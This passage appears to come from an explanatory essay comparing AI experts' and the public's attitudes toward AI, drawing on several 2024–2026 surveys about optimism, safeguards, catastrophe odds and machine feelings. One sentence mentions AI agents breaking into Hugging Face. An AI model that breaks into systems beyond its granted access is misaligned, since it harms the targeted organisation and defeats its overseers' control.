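In both groups, most people wanted developers to introduce safeguards now (85% of the public and 68% of researchers), though the statement didn't specify which risks the safeguards were for. Few people in either group wanted governments to stay out altogether. Each respondent saw only half of the policy statements, so the percentages have margins of error of about 5 or 6 points. The 24-point gap between the groups on whether developers should ever build such systems is still too large to be due to chance.

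So the public's greater caution doesn't always come from making different forecasts from experts. It could come from a lower tolerance for risk, less trust in developers or less interest in the benefits. The study can't separate these explanations. Machine feelings may be a special case, because neither group has much evidence for a forecast.

It found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list for which a majority of researchers thought this. People who believe therapy requires feelings will expect therapists to keep their jobs for as long as machines have none, while many researchers see no such barrier.

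### A small survey with gloomier practitioners

Not every survey finds that people who work on AI are mostly hopeful. For Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 76 practitioners from universities and companies and 212 members of the public answered questions in 2025. The practitioners were more positive than the public, but about half of them still thought AI was bad for society:

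| | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society is negative now | 46% | 83% |
| Its impact will be negative in future | 51% | 77% |
| AI has no net benefit in any of the areas listed | 21% | 56% |
| Companies may train AI on public data without copyright holders' consent | 31% | 4% |

Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university email lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey answers, and encouraged them to pass the survey on. Most were European and more than half were millennials. Respondents volunteered, and people often pass surveys on to friends who agree with them. The 83% is more than twice the share of Americans who expected a negative impact in Annenberg's random samples, so it can't represent the public of any country.

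The practitioners' results have the same weakness, and with 76 people the margin of error would be 11 points even in a random sample. The rise from 46% to 51% between present and future is therefore not evidence that practitioners expect things to get worse. The difference from Pew's experts, 56% of whom expected a positive impact, could be due to the region (Europe rather than America), the year (2025 rather than 2024), or which mailing lists the invitation reached. The direction of the gap between practitioners and the public holds despite these problems, and it is the same in Pew's surveys and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

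### Expecting both great benefits and disasters

On the institute's panel, the groups that are most hopeful about AI also give the highest odds of serious harm.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Average expected size of AI's impact by 2040, on a 10-point scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

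The middle row uses a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by how much they changed society, for better or worse. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025, while the public's had barely changed.

The last row, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), counts any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Panellists most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure. Someone can be fairly sure that this will happen once in 25 years and still expect AI to do more good than harm, just as most people are glad to have cars even though they kill far more than 50 people every day.

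This explains much of the apparent contradiction. If you think AI will be as important as electricity, you have reason to expect more accidents and more cures than someone who thinks it will matter about as much as credit cards. How large the effects will be is a separate question from whether they will be good overall.

The risk of catastrophe is harder to reconcile with optimism, because ordinary benefits would not make up for it. The institute asked how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert said 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid case, experts put the chance of a catastrophe that large from any cause at 15%, so they see AI as the largest part of the danger.

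Yet the same panel also expects the largest benefits if progress is rapid. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert thinks that in a rapid-progress world:

- tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will kill 500,000 people in 2050, compared with 1.65 million if progress is slow and about 2.5 million in 2023;
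- US life expectancy will be 95 in 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow;
- advanced economies will grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than twice their recent rate.

An expert can say that AI's impact will be positive, because that is the most likely outcome, and still think there is a one in ten chance that it kills hundreds of millions of people. The question about the country also covers 20 years, while the catastrophe forecasts run to 2100. AI Impacts' respondents were likewise both optimistic and seriously worried.

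Calculating the panel's overall odds of catastrophe requires knowing how likely experts think rapid progress is, which can't be determined from the disputed scenario question. For example, an expert who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and treats everything else as slow would put the risk by 2100 at 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). Accounting for moderate progress would make the figure somewhat higher, because it presumably carries more risk than slow progress.

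The public on the panel also answered consistently, expecting smaller effects than experts did, giving lower odds of disaster and being less hopeful. Their pessimism seems to be more about everyday life. Only 37% of them thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 58% of experts. About two-thirds of both groups thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

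These low odds are a little surprising, because most Americans tell other pollsters that there is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The panel's public members may be less anxious than other people, or people may rate the risk lower when they have to choose a number rather than a word. All three of the institute's surveys also closed by 7 July 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

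### How much each explanation accounts for

The shortage of women among the experts accounts for about 6 points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public in expecting AI to have a positive impact on the country. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected a positive impact. The overall figure of 56% implies that about 74% of the experts were men. If half had been women, about 50% of the experts would have expected a positive impact, and the gap would have been 33 points. Female experts were also more positive than men among the public (22%).

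Knowledge of AI probably explains why experts expect bigger effects, but it explains their hopefulness less well. Male and female experts differ by 27 points in their views of AI's impact, though both work in the field. Superforecasters, whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose for their record on other subjects, are at least as hopeful as the AI experts. The Rutgers researchers found that ordinary Americans who use AI every day are neither much better informed about it nor less worried.

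Interest in the subject may matter more than expertise. The gap between experts and the public is 39 points in Pew's survey, but about 16 in the project whose public group consists of people who like making forecasts. If the two projects differed in no other way, engagement would account for more than half of Pew's gap. That is an upper estimate, because the answer options may also have differed, and people who enjoy forecasting probably differ from others in schooling and income.

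The effect of income is hard to separate from other factors. AI experts are mostly well paid, which makes it easier to welcome a technology that may eliminate jobs. If high earners outside the field were twice as likely as the average adult to expect AI to have a positive impact on the country, 34% of them would expect one, still 22 points below Pew's experts. Testing the effect of income would require comparing AI experts with people of similar pay and education in other fields, such as civil engineers.

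Loakman and Lin's survey allows a similar comparison. Technology workers outside AI made up 30% of their public sample, and their answers didn't differ significantly from those of the other public respondents. This suggests that technical training and a good salary aren't enough to make people optimistic. But with only about 64 such workers, a difference would have to reach roughly 15 points to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate one.

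Self-interest fits some of the evidence well. Three-quarters of Pew's experts expect AI to benefit them personally, and experts who work at companies trust companies more than experts at universities do. Loakman and Lin suggest that a conflict of interest may explain the copyright dispute, since practitioners' careers depend on getting data quickly, while some of the people who wrote that data risk being replaced. Practitioners in their study were nearly eight times as likely as the public to approve of training without consent.

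Self-interest explains the forecasts much less well. In LEAP's early surveys, economists, computer scientists, policy specialists and industry staff gave similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. If money shaped what people expect, the industry staff should have stood out. However, few of them work for frontier companies, and money could affect whether people welcome a future without affecting whether they predict it. People who dislike AI also seldom choose to work on it, which is a milder form of self-interest that comparing salaries would not reveal.

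Some of the gap is probably because experts and the public think of different things when they hear "AI". In Pew's surveys, the two groups largely agree when a question names a familiar harm, such as false information or biased decisions, and disagree when it asks about AI in general. An expert may think of drug discovery, while a shop assistant may think of fake videos and unhelpful customer service chatbots. The question about truck drivers also fits this explanation, because experts were more likely to have driverless vehicles in mind. But the groups also differ on some specific subjects, by 31 points on job losses and 20 points on human connection.

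People may also interpret "positive" differently. LEAP's forecasters expect AI to make people healthier and richer, but they expect the world's average life satisfaction to rise only from 5.4 to about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10 by 2040, however fast AI progresses. Someone who judges a technology by cures and economic growth would call that a success, but someone who judges it by whether people are happier would see almost no benefit to weigh against the lost jobs.

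In the study of subjective experience, experts and the public still disagreed despite a shared definition and similar forecasts. The remaining disagreement may be partly about who gets to decide. Experts can change jobs, publish criticism or influence how a system works, while most other people can only live with the result. Researchers could test this by asking both groups whether they would accept the same AI system under different owners, such as a private company, an elected government or an international body. If giving the public a say in how the system was run narrowed the gap, better information about AI would do little to close it.
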